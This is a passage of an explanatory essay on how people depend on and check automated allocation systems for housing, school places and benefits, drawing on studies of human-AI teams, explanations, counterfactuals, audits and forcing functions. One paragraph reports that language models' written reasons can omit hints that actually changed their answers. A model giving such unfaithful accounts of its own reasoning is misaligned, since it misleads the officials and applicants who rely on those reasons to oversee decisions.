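People already depend on many things they do not understand. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that this is a strength of markets. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers worldwide use less of it without knowing why it is scarce. No central office could collect the knowledge that the price sums up. Patients likewise take medicines whose chemistry they could not explain. If such ignorance is usually harmless, it is not obvious why ignorance about a housing formula should be dangerous.

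Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that people can use an AI system responsibly without fully understanding it, provided that they have good character and judgement and know a minimum about what the system does. In one of their examples, security software flags an unarmed man as a threat. The guard watching the video can see that the man has no weapon, and doesn't need to know anything about the software to overrule it.

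The three tests show where allocation systems differ from prices. A manufacturer who thinks tin is too expensive can try aluminium or another supplier, and a trader who misjudges the price loses money and has reason to find out why. A patient can ask another doctor, who was trained separately and might disagree. An applicant refused a flat usually has no second housing office to try, and the first office may never learn that it was wrong. People can safely depend on something they don't understand when they have an alternative and somebody else can find its errors. Hayek's argument is therefore a good reply to the claim that every citizen must understand every system, but a weak defence of a single system that nobody can check.

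Wood and Rebera's argument has a different limit, which is that it relies on the user's judgement, and years of automation may erode that judgement. The guard can recognise an unarmed man because life outside the job keeps that ability in use, but a caseworker's sense of which families are in danger comes mostly from the job.

### When human overrides make things worse

Keeping people in charge can lower the quality of decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

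The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One research team in the pool found both patterns with the same experimental design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

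Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations they studied, a person made the final decision, as officials do in many allocation systems.

Studies of generative AI show the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The analysis also excluded simple predictive models, so the 2024 results are probably a better guide to risk scores.

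These findings are a serious objection to letting officials override an accurate system whenever they like. They are weaker evidence that the officials are useless, because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In the typical study, people judged about 30 cases in one session, without practicing first or being told which answers were right. Only ten papers included feedback on results.

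People and automated systems together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone when people got feedback (by 0.12), and worse when they did not (by 0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random. The results justify better experiments but don't prove that feedback would solve the problem. Allocation offices would also find feedback hard to supply, since a caseworker who closes a report may never hear what happened to the child.

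The experiments also compared accuracy only on a fixed set of cases with a fixed system, so they didn't measure another risk of dependence, that an office loses the staff who can tell when the system has got worse. Suppose an office decides 1,000 cases a year, and overrides by capable staff raise the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 60. An office without such staff avoids those ten mistakes a year. But if an update adds 100 wrong decisions a year, capable staff would notice immediately, while the other office would take two years. It would make 200 extra mistakes in that time, as many as overrides cause in twenty years. On these invented figures, capable staff are worth keeping if such an update happens more than once in twenty years.

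"Immediately" is optimistic, because the fault in the liver scheme's predictions for cancer patients lasted more than four years even though the scheme had skilled statisticians. The two aims also conflict less than the example suggests, because an office can employ people who judge some cases independently without letting them overrule the software in every case. Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) say their estimates do not establish how working with AI affects learning or how well people retain skills over time, so their analysis cannot settle how valuable such people are.

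### Whether markets or voters would correct a bad system

If a system serves people badly, a competitor might offer a better one, or voters might elect somebody who promises to scrap it. But competition works best when the people harmed by a bad product can stop buying it. In public housing, the agency buys the software rather than the applicants, and it sees the price and the number of cases closed more easily than it sees a family wrongly refused. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition can also make matters worse, because firms that insist on close human oversight may lose to faster and cheaper rivals.

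They also doubt that one institution will keep another in check. Institutions can influence each other in either direction, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both public policy and public attitudes to smoking. A remedy may also only move the problem. If the state supported everyone who lost a job to AI, people would depend on the state instead of on employers, while the state would depend less on its people. These are reasons to doubt that correction will work, but they fall well short of showing that it must fail.

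Recent cases give the optimists some support. Poland's profiles lasted five years. Patients and doctors challenged the liver score, and NHSBT agreed to a review that recommended replacing it. Campaigners obtained records of Medicare's approval programme within its first year.

In these cases, though, people outside the institution could find out what the system was doing and explain what was wrong with it. Voters cannot demand that the government correct an error nobody has found, and a new government that wants to abandon a system still needs staff who can run the service without it. Even a successful challenge may achieve little if the agency has no alternative ready, as in Arkansas, where legislators cleared the way for the algorithm to return within days of the ruling.

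## Which explanations help people understand an allocation?

A parent may be able to work out by hand which school her child will get and still not know that she should list her favourite first. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, an experiment with 287 Cornell University students and 255 volunteers from an online platform. Each person competed with three computerised players for four prizes worth different sums of money. In every round the software assigned the prizes by deferred acceptance, the procedure Seattle adopted in 1999, so ranking the prizes honestly could never hurt them. The researchers varied only what they told people beforehand.

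After ten rounds, everyone took a test on whether it was safe to rank the prizes honestly. Thirteen of its 18 questions were logical, such as whether a different ranking could have won a better prize. The other five were practical, such as whether it is ever necessary to rank the most valuable prize second.

| What people learned beforehand | Average test score | Rounds with an honest ranking |
|---|---|---|
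| Almost nothing | 54% | 48% |
| The steps, described in the usual way | 56% | 56% |
| The steps, arranged as a "menu" | 58% | 50% |
| The property, in textbook form | 62% | 53% |
| The property, as a "menu" | 71% | 59% |

The second group trained thoroughly with an on-screen tool, moving prizes and players through each proposal and rejection. In the last exercise, which took ten proposals, 76% got the whole outcome right at the first attempt. Yet the group scored only two points more on the test than people who knew almost nothing about the procedure. More than half of the group got all five practical questions wrong, which is much worse than guessing, because they consistently believed that they should rank tactically.

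### The menu description

The description that worked best has two steps. First, the computer uses everybody else's rankings to work out which prizes you could get. Then it gives you whichever of those you ranked highest. Your own ranking can't affect which prizes you could get, so an honest ranking gets you the one you like best among them.

Farah's case from the Seattle example shows why this is true of schools. Without her, George gets Hill and Hana gets Lake. Farah has lower priority than George at Hill, so she can't get Hill whatever she lists. She has higher priority than Hana at Lake, and Park has a free place, so her menu is Lake and Park. If she lists Hill, Lake, Park, the computer skips Hill and gives her Lake. If George moves away, Hill is on her menu too, and the same honest list gets her Hill. A parent can see that listing schools tactically is pointless without knowing which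 schools are on the menu.

The people who scored 71% never learned how the computer works out the menu. When the researchers added that calculation to the explanation, only 44% of people completed the final exercise correctly at the first attempt, and the average test score was 58%. Gonczarowski and colleagues suspect that the extra detail hid the part that mattered. The textbook version was as short as the successful one and mathematically equivalent to it. It correctly stated that the prize you get by submitting a ranking is always at least as high on that ranking as the prize you would get by submitting a different one, but readers had to work out why this makes it safe to rank the prizes honestly.

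Behaviour changed less than understanding did. People who had read the short menu description ranked honestly in 59% of rounds, against 48% for those who knew almost nothing and 56% for those who had learned the steps. But people who scored above 75% on the test, whatever description they had read, ranked honestly in 83% of rounds, against 46% for everyone else. Honest ranking rose little between poor and middling test scores, then jumped at scores of around 75 to 80%.

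The jump helps explain why the average effect was small. The short menu description put 43% of its readers above 75% on the test, compared with 5% of the group that knew almost nothing. If crossing that line raises honest ranking by about 36 points, the two groups should differ by about 0.38 × 36 = 14 points. The actual difference was 11. But the researchers had not planned this analysis before the experiment, and they gave the test after the rounds, so people who had already chosen to rank honestly may have given answers that matched their choice. The pattern remained after adjustment for education-related differences such as cognitive scores.

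Even with the best description, most readers were closer to the wrong answer than the right one on the practical questions. The description also helped the Cornell students more than the online volunteers, so a school district that printed it in a leaflet might help well-educated families most. The district would need to test it with other families before relying on it.

### Parents who passed the quiz

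Students playing for prizes may not behave like parents choosing schools. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) recruited 324 parents around Colchester in England, and 216 students for comparison. Groups of 18 competed for 18 places at seven invented schools. The researchers assigned each parent an order of preference for the schools and paid her £55 if she got the top one and £2 if she got the bottom one. She could see how many places each school had, how many people had priority over her there and how many had it as their favourite. As in real admissions, she could submit a list only once.

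One third of the parents faced deferred acceptance. Another third faced a variant, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which is meant to give some pupils better places but overrides some priorities to do so. The rest faced a rank-minimising rule, which ignores priorities and is designed to place pupils as high on their lists as possible overall. Parents can benefit from ranking tactically under the last two.

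| Share of all parents | Deferred acceptance | Efficiency-adjusted | Rank-minimising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted their true order | 26% | 29% | 23% |
| Misreported and got a worse school | 13% | 27% | 41% |
| Misreported and got a better school | 0% | 0% | 6% |

Parents misreported their school preferences about as often when misreporting could never help them as when it could. The measure is strict, counting even a swap of the sixth and seventh schools as misreporting. Typically, parents moved a school down their list because it seemed out of reach, or moved a popular one up.

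About 88% of the parents had passed a quiz on the procedure, and Freer and colleagues conclude that gross misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the misreporting. They also point out that parents rarely made the most obvious mistake, which was failing to rank their favourite school first when it was certain to admit their child. Under deferred acceptance, only 4% of parents in this position made that mistake, compared with a third of students.

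But passing a quiz on a procedure is weak evidence that someone knows how to respond to it. Most of the people who learned the usual steps from Gonczarowski and colleagues could calculate the result perfectly, yet as a group they knew hardly more about whether honesty was safe than people who had learned almost nothing. The parents, too, may have been careful and understood the steps but drawn the wrong conclusions from them. Consistent with this, parents and students who scored higher on a reasoning test were less likely to submit an honest list.

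Freer and colleagues conclude that a district should choose a rule that limits the harm from mistakes, and this lesson holds on either reading. Under deferred acceptance, only about one in six of the parents who misreported their preferences got a worse school as a result, though that school was on average more than two places lower on their own list. The choice of rule probably protected more families than any leaflet would have.

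### Showing people the weights

School matching has a simple property that can be explained in one sentence. A predictive score may have no such property, so its designers often try to make the model itself easier to see. The housing office could do this by printing the model's weights beside every applicant's total.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people, on how a model's presentation affects the people using it. Participants estimated what flats in one New York neighbourhood had sold for, with help from a price model. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat, and only some participants saw its weights as well as its predictions. All versions gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every flat, so any difference in people's estimates came from how the model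 looked.

The two-fact model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who could see these weights were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-fact model with its weights hidden. On ordinary flats, people would have done better on average by following the model than by adjusting its predictions.

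Surprisingly, when the model badly overpriced a flat, people who could see its weights corrected the price less than people who could not. One such flat had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model valued the bathrooms alone at more than a million dollars because it added about $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Seeing that weight might be expected to help people notice the error. The same result appeared when the researchers scaled prices down to ordinary American levels, and again in the fourth experiment.

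The most likely explanation is that the numbers distracted people from the flat itself. People may also have stuck to their own guesses. In the first two experiments, everyone had to guess the model's prediction before giving a price. Those who knew the weights guessed, correctly, that the prediction would be high, and then gave a price near their guess. The others assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed low and gave a low price. But the difference remained in the fourth experiment, which didn't ask for guesses, so the guesses can't fully explain it.

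Two changes to the procedure removed the disadvantage of visible weights. In the third experiment, people priced every flat themselves before they saw the model. In the fourth, some people saw a red warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved estimates whether or not people could see the weights, and the two groups then did about equally well. But the researchers knew which flats were odd because they had made them up. An office would need a way to detect unusual cases, and it would miss the kinds nobody had thought of.

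In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had seen the two simple weights on earlier flats gave first estimates for new flats, before seeing the model's predictions, that were closer to those predictions. They had apparently begun to price flats as the model did. A caseworker who knows the housing formula by heart may similarly start to think of families in terms of points. If she then agrees with the software, her agreement is weaker evidence that it is right.

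In the first two experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw all eight of the model's weights made the largest errors in guessing its predictions and in pricing the flats. None of this is a reason to keep weights secret. The researchers found flats that their model would misprice by looking at its weights and noticing how heavily it counted bathrooms. Someone with time to search for a model's weak points can use the weights this way, but someone judging a single case mostly just has more to read.

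The participants were members of the public who were paid a flat fee however well they did. Caseworkers who know their field might notice a strange case more easily, and an experiment on one pricing formula can't show how they would use a risk score.

### One refusal and what would have changed it

An applicant usually wants to know about her own case. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people what change in the facts would have produced a different result, without revealing how the model works. In their example, a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. They wanted organisations to offer such explanations for every automated decision, favourable or not, even where the law does not require them.

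Suppose an agency pays a rent supplement to anyone with at least 40 points. Each applicant starts with 100, loses one point for each £5 of weekly income and one for each £500 of savings, and gains ten for each child. Nadia earns £300 a week, has £6,000 in savings and has one child, so she gets 100 − 60 − 12 + 10 = 38 points, and the agency refuses her.

| What could have been different | Points | Result |
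|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38 | refused |
| Weekly income of £290 | 40 | paid |
| Savings of £5,000 | 40 | paid |
| Two children | 48 | paid |

The agency could truthfully put any of the last three rows in its letter. Wachter and colleagues say that the ideal explanation changes the facts as little as possible, but which change is smallest depends on how one measures it. For example, £10 is less than £1,000, but £10 a week comes to £520 a year.

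The choice of explanation affects what Nadia does next. If she reads only about her income, she may decide to work an hour less. If she reads about her savings, she may realise that the agency has counted a £1,000 deposit she paid to her landlord last month, and complain. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving several varied explanations in many situations, and considering what the person can change.

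"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" shows that an explanation's usefulness can depend on how distance is measured. It uses a model that predicted law students' scores from their earlier grades, an entrance test and their race, and reports what would have given each student an average prediction. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and a test result of 18.3, one distance measure gave an absurd answer, a grade average of 8.4 and a test result of 20.6. Another left the grade average unchanged and raised the test result to 34.9. Both answers correctly described the model, but only the second was useful to the student.

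In the same example, the recommended method gave both black students the explanation that their prediction would have been average if they had been white and had a certain test result. An explanation of one case can therefore expose a dependence on race that the organisation would prefer not to disclose. But an organisation that chooses which explanation to send could look for one that omits race.

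Counterfactual explanations have practical advantages. The agency only has to run the model again with different facts, which it can do with any model, however complicated. It doesn't have to publish the formula or anyone else's data. Nadia also learns which entries in her file to check first. Without that, a person with thousands of records might have to go through them all.

Her letter doesn't show the general pattern, such as whether the agency refuses more single parents than couples or whether a child counts for too little. Under this formula she could infer that £10 of weekly income matters as much as £1,000 of savings for everybody, but with a predictive model that equivalence might hold only for people very like her. An advice charity that collected several hundred letters could begin to see the general pattern, as Legal Aid of Arkansas did by representing several people at once.

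A fact that the software wrongly ignores will never appear in such a letter, because changing it would not change the result. If someone's diabetes made no difference to her hours of care, the letter would not mention it. To find the mistake, she would have to ask how many hours she would have received without diabetes, and learn that the number was the same. An explanation that lets people ask their own questions, as the public calculator for the liver score did, is therefore better at revealing omissions than a letter written by the agency. A patient could use such a calculator to see that her score would rise if she did not have a tumour.

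Counterfactuals are also a poor guide to future decisions when applicants compete for a scarce good, though they reliably explain past ones. Nadia doesn't face this problem because her threshold is fixed. If her income falls to £290 and nothing else changes, she can expect the supplement. Eve lost a flat to Daniel by two points, but next month she may face different rivals, and the points that would have won this time may not be enough. With donor livers, a patient's score also changes with every donor.

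It also treats each fact as if it could change alone, though having a second child would also affect Nadia's income and savings. Wachter and colleagues accept this simplification because working out how all the facts influence one another would be very hard, and someone checking her file for errors doesn't need to know.

### Do explanations help officials reject bad advice?

An official who reviews recommendations needs to tell good ones from bad. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for excessive reliance into those that make people consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the system and its reliability. Explanations belong to the second group, and they have had mixed results.

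According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier studies found that written explanations supporting an AI prediction cause over-reliance, because people tend to believe plausible text without examining its logic or accuracy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a milder effect in an experiment on advice from a system that combined several kinds of data. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time when it came with an explanation in ordinary language and 69.9% of the time when it didn't. They corrected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance.

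Applied to 1,000 cases in which the advice is right 900 times, those percentages give the following picture.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed, out of 900 | 629 | 671 |
| Wrong advice corrected, out of 100 | 40 | 38 |

An office with software this good would make about 40 more correct decisions if it added explanations, but it would let through about 60 of the software's 100 mistakes either way. A persuasive text with no real information could produce the same gain by making people more willing to agree with the software. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* itself warns against reading the result as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

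The effect may depend on who gets the explanation and when. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who overruled a tool more accurate than they were, might have benefited from a reason to trust it. *Adjust for Trust* proposes giving explanations only when a person's trust is low. This is meant to prevent unjustified rejections without causing as many unjustified acceptances. *From Text to Trust* (2025) cites a study that highlighted only the parts of an explanation that matched people's own reasoning. They agreed with the model more and over-relied on it less. For a caseworker, though, the most valuable part of an explanation may be the one that doesn't match her reasoning, because it could point to something she has missed.

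Explanations can also make people feel that they understand more than they do. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil used the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's tendency to overrate their understanding of how something works until they have to explain it. The accountants at AccComp may have had something like this illusion, since they felt they could look up the software's reasoning whenever they needed it. In the first price experiment, people who saw the two simple weights were a quarter of a point more confident, on a five-point scale, that the model was right than people who used the hidden eight-fact model. They were no better at using it, and the difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

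An agency that wants to know whether an explanation works should give people a task, such as working out a new case or deciding whether a particular answer could hurt an applicant, rather than ask them if they found the explanation clear.

### Reasons written by a language model

Language models can now write a polite, specific refusal letter in seconds. How far anyone should trust the reasons in it depends on what the model did. If the agency's formula produced Nadia's 38 points and the model only put the result and the counterfactuals into plain English, the model may still have got a figure wrong, but a clerk can check the letter against the calculation.

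If the language model instead assessed the application itself and then wrote down why, its stated reason is more text from the same system and may not describe what produced the decision. Researchers have tested this by adding hints to questions, and have found many cases in which a hint changed a model's answer but the model's written reasoning never mentioned it. Such reasons can be accurate, but a reader can't tell from the text alone which ones are.

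The agency can test a stated reason by running the case again. If the letter gives Nadia's savings as the reason for refusing her, the agency can set her savings to zero and see whether the model still refuses her. A second refusal would show that the letter was at best incomplete. The agency can also change details the letter did not mention, such as her name or neighbourhood, to see whether they matter. A language model may give different answers to the same question, so each version needs several runs. A reason that passes this test for Nadia may also fail it for the next applicant.

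A supervisor can still use an unverified reason. She can ask whether "savings above the limit" would be a proper ground for refusal, as she would with a colleague's argument, and reverse the decision if it would not. But she should not treat the reason as a record of how the software reached its result.

### Choosing an explanation

Each form of explanation improves a different kind of understanding, and each has its own test.

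| Explanation | What it mainly improves | How to test whether it worked |
|---|---|---|
| The steps, or visible weights in a simple model | Mechanics | People calculate the result for a new applicant |
| A short statement of a general fact, such as the menu description | Properties | People judge whether an honest answer could ever hurt |
| Counterfactuals | The case reason | The applicant can name a change that would have mattered, and check the entry in her file |
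| Reasons from a language model that made the decision | Nothing reliably, unless someone tests them | The agency changes the stated fact and runs the case again |

The table omits independent judgement because none of these experiments showed that explaining a model improves it. The red warning came closest, but it was about the flat rather than the model.

The housing office should tell Eve which two or three changes would have won her the flat, and that the competition may differ next month. Her caseworker would probably get more from a list of what the formula leaves out, including mould, than from another copy of its weights.

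## Which other measures keep people able to check a system?

An error in a grading system affected more than 100 students who applied to Boston's selective public schools in 2019 and 2020. Some lost places they should have had, and others got in despite being ineligible, as Sirguiado and Xie (2026) report in *Credibility in School Choice*. A student's tutor, not the district's internal audit, found the error, according to *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2024).

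To find the error, somebody had to compare the admission results with the rules. Explaining the rules better would not have exposed it, because the district wasn't following them. Some measures make such comparisons easier for outsiders, while others keep an agency's own staff practised enough to notice when a result looks wrong.

### Simpler models

Outsiders can check a model most easily when it is short enough to read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build interpretable models for these decisions instead of building opaque ones and trying to explain them afterwards. Explanations added afterwards can be wrong. If they match the model in 90% of cases, one applicant in ten gets a false explanation of her result and can't tell that it is false.

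*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions the usual objection that a simple model makes more mistakes. It says that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box, and that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. Evidence from Togo partly supports this. The ten-question scorecard there found more of the poorest people than the phone model did, but it needed answers the government did not have. An agency can find out which kind of model makes fewer mistakes on its own data by building both and comparing them.

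The comparison should be based on how many wrong decisions remain after staff review. Say a complex model is wrong in 40 of 1,000 cases and a simple one in 50. If staff catch 10% of the complex model's errors, 36 remain. If they can follow how the simple model reached each result and so catch 40% of its errors, 30 remain. The simple model leaves fewer errors as long as staff catch more than 28% of them. They might not catch that many, since seeing the weights did not help people correct the oddest valuations in the flat-price experiments.

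### Trying out cases

A public calculator like the one for the liver score is useful even when nobody can read the model. An applicant learns about her own case and perhaps a few of the system's properties, and an adviser who enters many clients' cases can learn more. The main ongoing task is keeping the calculator up to date. NHSBT has revised the liver score more than once, and a calculator with the old weights would have misled patients after each change. An agency can avoid this by running the calculator on the same code as the real system.

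Before launch, an agency can run the new system on everybody in its existing files and list who would gain and who would lose. Trying one case at a time won't find every fault, because there are too many combinations of facts to test. The liver score uses 28 facts, and even if each had only two possible values, there would be more than 268 million combinations.

Arkansas could have done this if it kept its records from 2013 to 2016, when nurses asked the long list of questions but still set the hours of care themselves. The state could have run the recorded answers through the new algorithms and compared the two sets of hours for each diagnosis. The nurses' figures were not necessarily right, but an unusually large cut for people with cerebral palsy would have been a reason to ask the vendor, before anybody lost care, how the software handled that diagnosis.

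A simulation shows only what its designers choose to count. The liver score's developers counted deaths and years of life. Both totals can improve while younger patients do worse, so an agency should also report them by age and diagnosis. A replay of old files also assumes that people will behave as they did before, but under a new rule families may change their school lists or doctors may decline more livers.

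### Audits and registers

Once a system is running, an auditor can compare its results with the rules. The inspector general of Chicago's Board of Education did this for more than 18,200 elementary-school admissions in 2016–17, and nearly 6,900 failed the audit. According to the audit report quoted by Grigoryan and Möller, many principals did not know all the rules, which the district had scattered across several locations. Others knew the rules but favoured staff members' children or screened out applicants with poor attendance. Some failures may have been only paperwork errors.

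An audit of the software alone would have missed most of this, because people had broken the rules around it. In Gothenburg, Sweden, the software was at fault. According to Sirguiado and Xie, a new computer system miscalculated how close children lived to schools in 2020 and produced nearly 450 incorrect assignments. An auditor therefore has to start from the final list of who got what and work backwards. Audits also have to be repeated, since in 2023, after the earlier error had come to light, Boston gave dozens more students wrong information about whether they could apply to its selective schools.

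People can't ask for an audit of a system they have never heard of. A public register lists an agency's automated systems and what each one is for. Liver patients could at least have learned from one that a score existed, though probably not that being young counted against them. But readers can't tell whether a system is missing from the register or doesn't exist, so a housing applicant who finds no relevant entry may wrongly conclude that a person decided her case. An auditor could check for omissions by comparing the register with the agency's software purchases.

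Registers are more useful if their entries have dates. Seattle's parents needed only one line saying that since 1999 schools had held places provisionally until the last round, and that it was safe to list schools in order of preference. The district could have written that line with almost no effort.

### How many parents does it take to prove a mistake?

Parents rarely have an auditor's access to the files, but they can compare what they know. Grigoryan and Möller ask how many applicants must pool their private information (their lists of schools and their priority at each one) to prove that a district departed from its announced rule. They call the number needed in the worst case the rule's auditability index.

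This example follows one of their proofs. Three schools, Ash, Beech and Cedar, have one place each. Ash gives priority to Jakob, then Leila, then Ines. Beech gives priority to Ines, then Leila, then Jakob. Cedar puts Leila first. The district has promised deferred acceptance, which would give every child their first choice, but a mistake swaps Ines's and Jakob's places.

| Pupil | List | Correct result | Announced result |
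|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Ash, Beech, Cedar | Ash | Beech |
| Jakob | Beech, Ash, Cedar | Beech | Ash |
| Leila | Cedar, Ash, Beech | Cedar | Cedar |

Ines and Jakob discover that each has the other's favourite school. The system may have worked correctly, even though this looks like proof of a mistake. If Leila had listed Ash first and Cedar second, she would have displaced Ines at Ash. Ines would then have displaced Jakob at Beech, and Jakob would have displaced Leila at Ash, leaving her with Cedar. This matches the result the district announced, so Ines and Jakob would need to see Leila's list to rule this explanation out.

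Ines and Leila can't prove the mistake without Jakob either, because he might have listed Ash first. Jakob and Leila can't prove it without Ines, because she might have listed Beech first. So all three have to come forward, and in a district with 5,000 applicants, some mistakes would take all 5,000 to prove. This example is not unusual, since Grigoryan and Möller find that the number of applicants needed tends to be large under deferred acceptance in almost all cases.

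Under the Boston mechanism, Ines and Jakob could prove the mistake by themselves. Ines applied to Ash in the first round, and Jakob could not have applied there before the second. If Ash rejected Ines in the first round, it had no places left for Jakob. Every departure from the Boston mechanism can be proved by some pair of applicants, so the mechanism's index is two. In *Auditability in School Choice*, Grigoryan and Möller prove the same for serial dictatorship, in which applicants choose in a fixed order from whatever is left.

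The index also matters to an auditor who sees only a sample of the files. A random tenth of the files has about a 1% chance of including both members of a particular pair, and a random half has a 25% chance. Under deferred acceptance, some mistakes can't be proved from any incomplete sample, even one that includes 99% of the applicants. An auditor with all the files can rerun the procedure, so full access is far more useful than access to most of the files.

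### What a district can publish

Many admissions systems publish each school's cutoff, the lowest score that earned a place there. An applicant can go down her ranked list and expect a place at the first school whose cutoff she meets. In *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*, Hakimov and Raghavan show that published cutoffs let students check whether their result is correct without seeing anyone else's preferences.

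But the check depends on the cutoffs being right. If Ash scores Jakob 90, Leila 80 and Ines 70, and admits Jakob by mistake, its cutoff will be 90, and Ines, with her 70, will conclude that she did not qualify. Grigoryan and Möller prove that deferred acceptance can remain as hard to audit as before even if a district publishes every assignment, every list and all the cutoffs.

Hakimov and Raghavan separately address students' doubts about whether the district used the promised procedure at all. They propose combining cutoffs with a procedure that asks each student for one school at a time, so that students learn from their own acceptances and rejections as it runs. In their model, students can then detect if a dishonest district switches procedures or gives out false information. A laboratory experiment strongly supported both parts of the proposal. The procedure would probably take longer,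 because families have to respond over several rounds instead of handing in one list.

Some authorities already accept worse procedures because people can check them. *Verifiable affirmative action in school admissions* (2025) reports that Chinese policymakers favour admitting high school students in stages, since students can easily compare their scores with the cutoff at each stage. These procedures can reward students who list schools tactically and can treat some students unfairly. A district that returned to the Boston mechanism to make mistakes easier to prove would face the same problem, and would again have to tell families like Farah's that an honest list could hurt them.

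It might not have to make that choice. Sirguiado and Xie reverse the ranking, finding deferred acceptance more credible than the Boston mechanism. They assume that each student checks alone, knows every school's priorities and sees at least her own assignment. If she sees that a child with lower priority got into a school she would have preferred, she knows at once under deferred acceptance that something is wrong. Under the Boston mechanism, the other child may just have listed the school higher.

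Sirguiado and Xie also count only departures that benefit at least one student, because they are mainly interested in favouritism. The swap of Ines and Jakob benefits nobody, so it doesn't count. If students can see everyone's assignment, another student can tell when someone departs from deferred acceptance to favour a student. If they see only their own, two less common procedures, top trading cycles and a version of efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, are more credible than deferred acceptance. Sirguiado and Xie think real systems are closer to the second situation.

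Publishing everyone's assignment would therefore protect deferred acceptance much better against favouritism, but children would lose some privacy. It would not be enough where lotteries break ties and students can't see one another's lottery numbers. In 2015, school officials in Washington, D.C., approved seven requests from politically connected families to bypass the school lottery.

### Do open rules invite cheating?

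Agencies often keep rules secret so that people can't game them. This worry is reasonable for facts that applicants can change, such as their savings. If the agency in the rent supplement example publishes its formula, Nadia learns that moving £1,000 of savings into her sister's account would get her the supplement. But the agency can publish the points for age without this risk, because applicants can't change their age.

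Secrecy offers limited protection against manipulation. Some unemployed people in Poland tried to game the profiling tool even though the government kept its workings secret. An agency can instead publish its rules and check some of the answers people give. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), a survey of procedures in which people report on one another, notes that the possibility of an audit can discourage false reports.

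The number of answers the agency has to check depends on the penalty. If a false claim brings in £1,000, and a person who is caught loses that money and pays a £4,000 fine, lying stops being worthwhile once the agency checks one claim in five, since 0.2 × 4,000 = 0.8 × 1,000. At £20 a check, that costs £4,000 for every 1,000 claims. With a larger fine, the agency could check fewer claims, but people who made an honest mistake would also have to pay it.

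Another option is to write rules under which no one gains by cheating. Perez-Richet and Skreta find in *Fraudproof Nonmarket Allocation Mechanisms* that such rules improve fairness and trust but allocate the good somewhat less efficiently. For example, a housing office might ignore unverified reports of damp, even though some are true and important. Escude (2024), in *Transparency in non-market allocations*, works out in theory when an allocator should reveal what she is looking for and when she should hide it. An agency could reasonably publish its weights but keep secret which claims it will check.

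### Deciding before the computer does

Published rules don't much help a caseworker who has stopped thinking about the cases herself. One remedy is to make her decide each case before she sees the software's recommendation. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick reaction and makes the person reason. Doctors and pilots have long used other forcing functions, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

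In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), such steps significantly reduced people's reliance on wrong advice compared with simply adding explanations, but people trusted and liked the system less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) summarises the earlier result as a trade-off in which the most effective steps were often those people found frustrating or cumbersome. Participants with a high "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard, also benefited disproportionately. A manager who asks staff whether they like the new step may therefore drop the most effective version, and the step may do the least for the staff who need it most.

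A caseworker's first judgement is valuable to the office as well as to the caseworker. The table shows 1,000 yes-or-no decisions in which the caseworker alone is right 80% of the time, the software is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Caseworker right** | 720 | 80 |
| **Caseworker wrong** | 180 | 20 |

The caseworker and the software agree in 740 of the 1,000 cases, and only 20 of these decisions (less than 3%) are wrong. The office can then spend its time on the 260 cases in which they disagree. The software is right in 180 of those, so the office should not automatically adopt the caseworker's decision. If she sees the recommendation first and always accepts it, there are no disagreements, and the office has 100 wrong decisions with no indication of which ones they are.

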